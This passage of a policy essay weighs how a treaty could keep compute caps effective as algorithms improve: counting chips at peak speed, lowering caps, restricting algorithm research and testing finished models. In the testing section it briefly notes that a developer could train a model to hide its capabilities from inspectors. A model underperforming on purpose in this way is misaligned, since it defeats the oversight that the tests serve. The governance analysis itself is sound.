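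These objections are weakest for unlocking. A chip's unlocked speed is set by its hardware, so inspectors can determine it once and apply it to every chip of that model. Gains from better execution are harder to measure, but inspectors don't have to measure them if they count each chip's peak speed, which better code can't exceed.

Inspectors could not record gains from better algorithms chip by chip in a register, because the gains depend on which algorithms a company runs. A company could run an old method or a new one on the same cluster, and two companies with identical clusters could differ in capability by a factor of ten. Governments would instead have to change the ceiling, restrict the research or test the models.

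### Counting the hardware's full potential

If a treaty counted each chip at its highest unlocked speed, in whichever number format gives the highest total, the count would already include gains from both unlocking and better execution. Inspectors would only need to know the chip model and the number of chips.

This would overstate how much work most clusters do. A university that runs its H100s at 20% utilisation would use up as much of its allowance as a company that runs them at 50%, although the company gets two and a half times as much work from each chip. The rule would also give every owner a reason to improve its code, so the total work done under the cap would rise for some years even if the number of chips stayed the same. A government that expected this could set the cap lower at the start, for instance by assuming 60% utilisation instead of today's 35%, but the cap would then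 be 42% smaller than current use justifies.

The rating also has to specify the number format. A count based on 16-bit speed would miss the B300's advantage over the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic, which matters more now that 4-bit training is becoming practical.

### Lowering the cap

Governments could lower a cap each year to offset better algorithms, but this would be expensive if the cap were on installed chips. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the company with 10,000 H100s would have to switch off 6,667 of them in the first year, which would have cost about $208 million at 2025 prices. Lowering a cap on training runs would be cheaper, because the company could still use all its chips to run existing models.

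A fixed schedule for lowering the cap would soon make it too loose or too strict if it assumed the wrong rate of software progress. If governments cut the cap threefold each year but software efficiency rose sixfold, the cap would be eight times too loose after three years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be eight times too strict. Both rates are well within the range that researchers consider possible.

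AI laws and proposals have left officials to adjust compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the revoked US executive order of 2023 gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power, and California's SB 1047 would have given one to a new state agency if the governor had not vetoed it. These thresholds triggered reporting and other duties rather than capping compute, so lowering one would create more paperwork without requiring anyone to switch off chips.

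Pistillo and colleagues warn that officials may have to act quickly, and suggest they could change a threshold before inviting comments. They also cite a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules if the law set a fixed interval. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a cap reviewed every two years would become nine times too loose between reviews.

Officials would also need good evidence that the rate had changed. Ho and colleagues tested on artificial data whether their method would detect a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress. It usually detected the change within two or three months, but when there was no change, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A government could use such a signal to start an investigation, but it would be weak grounds for ordering companies to switch off their clusters.

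A lower cap also covers more people. The MIRI drafters note that their monitoring threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall at the same rate as the computation that a dangerous model needs. If that computation fell by a factor of 3 each year, the threshold would reach a single H100 after two and a half years, and an ordinary gaming card with a third of an H100's speed a year later. If it fell by a factor of 6 each year, the threshold would reach the gaming card in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

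A safety margin would delay the problem. Pistillo and colleagues report that further training and other improvements to a finished model can be worth 5 to 30 times its original training computation, and they mention lower thresholds as a way to allow for this. If governments considered 10^24 FLOP dangerous, they could set the limit 30 times lower, at 3.3 × 10^22. That margin would also cover about three years of algorithmic progress if efficiency tripled each year, but only if improvements to finished models had not already used it up. In the meantime, the lower limit would prohibit many models that are probably harmless.

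### Restricting research

The MIRI draft would limit algorithm research to keep a cap from weakening in this way. The drafters admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they worry about sudden advances as well as the average rate of progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A yearly review would do little to address such a sudden advance.

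The restriction would be expensive because methods that make dangerous models cheaper to train often make harmless ones cheaper too. Without those methods, hospitals and small companies would pay more for their AI systems. The drafters think narrow rules would keep costs outside AI small.

To find violations, the drafters would rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so this approach seems feasible while the work needs experts. If AI models can do more of the work, as the test of training code suggests, a small group could do the research on chips it was allowed to have, and there would be fewer people to interview.

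### Testing what models can do

Tests of finished models would cover all the gains from software. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether the developer achieved that with more chips, faster code or a better algorithm. The MIRI drafters say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can yet predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it.

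Governments would also find it hard to test each other's models. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the same model the developer was using, without either side learning the other's secrets. Some Nvidia chips have a secure mode that could help by running only code that both sides have approved. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-equipped state, and they say the science of testing is still in its early stages. A developer could also train a model to hide what it can do, or improve the model after it passed the test.

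A test also comes after training, so by the time inspectors found a dangerous ability, the developer would already have the model and might have copied it. Inspectors would then have to control how people used the model as well as how developers trained new ones, and Scher and colleagues expect that to require much more intrusive measures.
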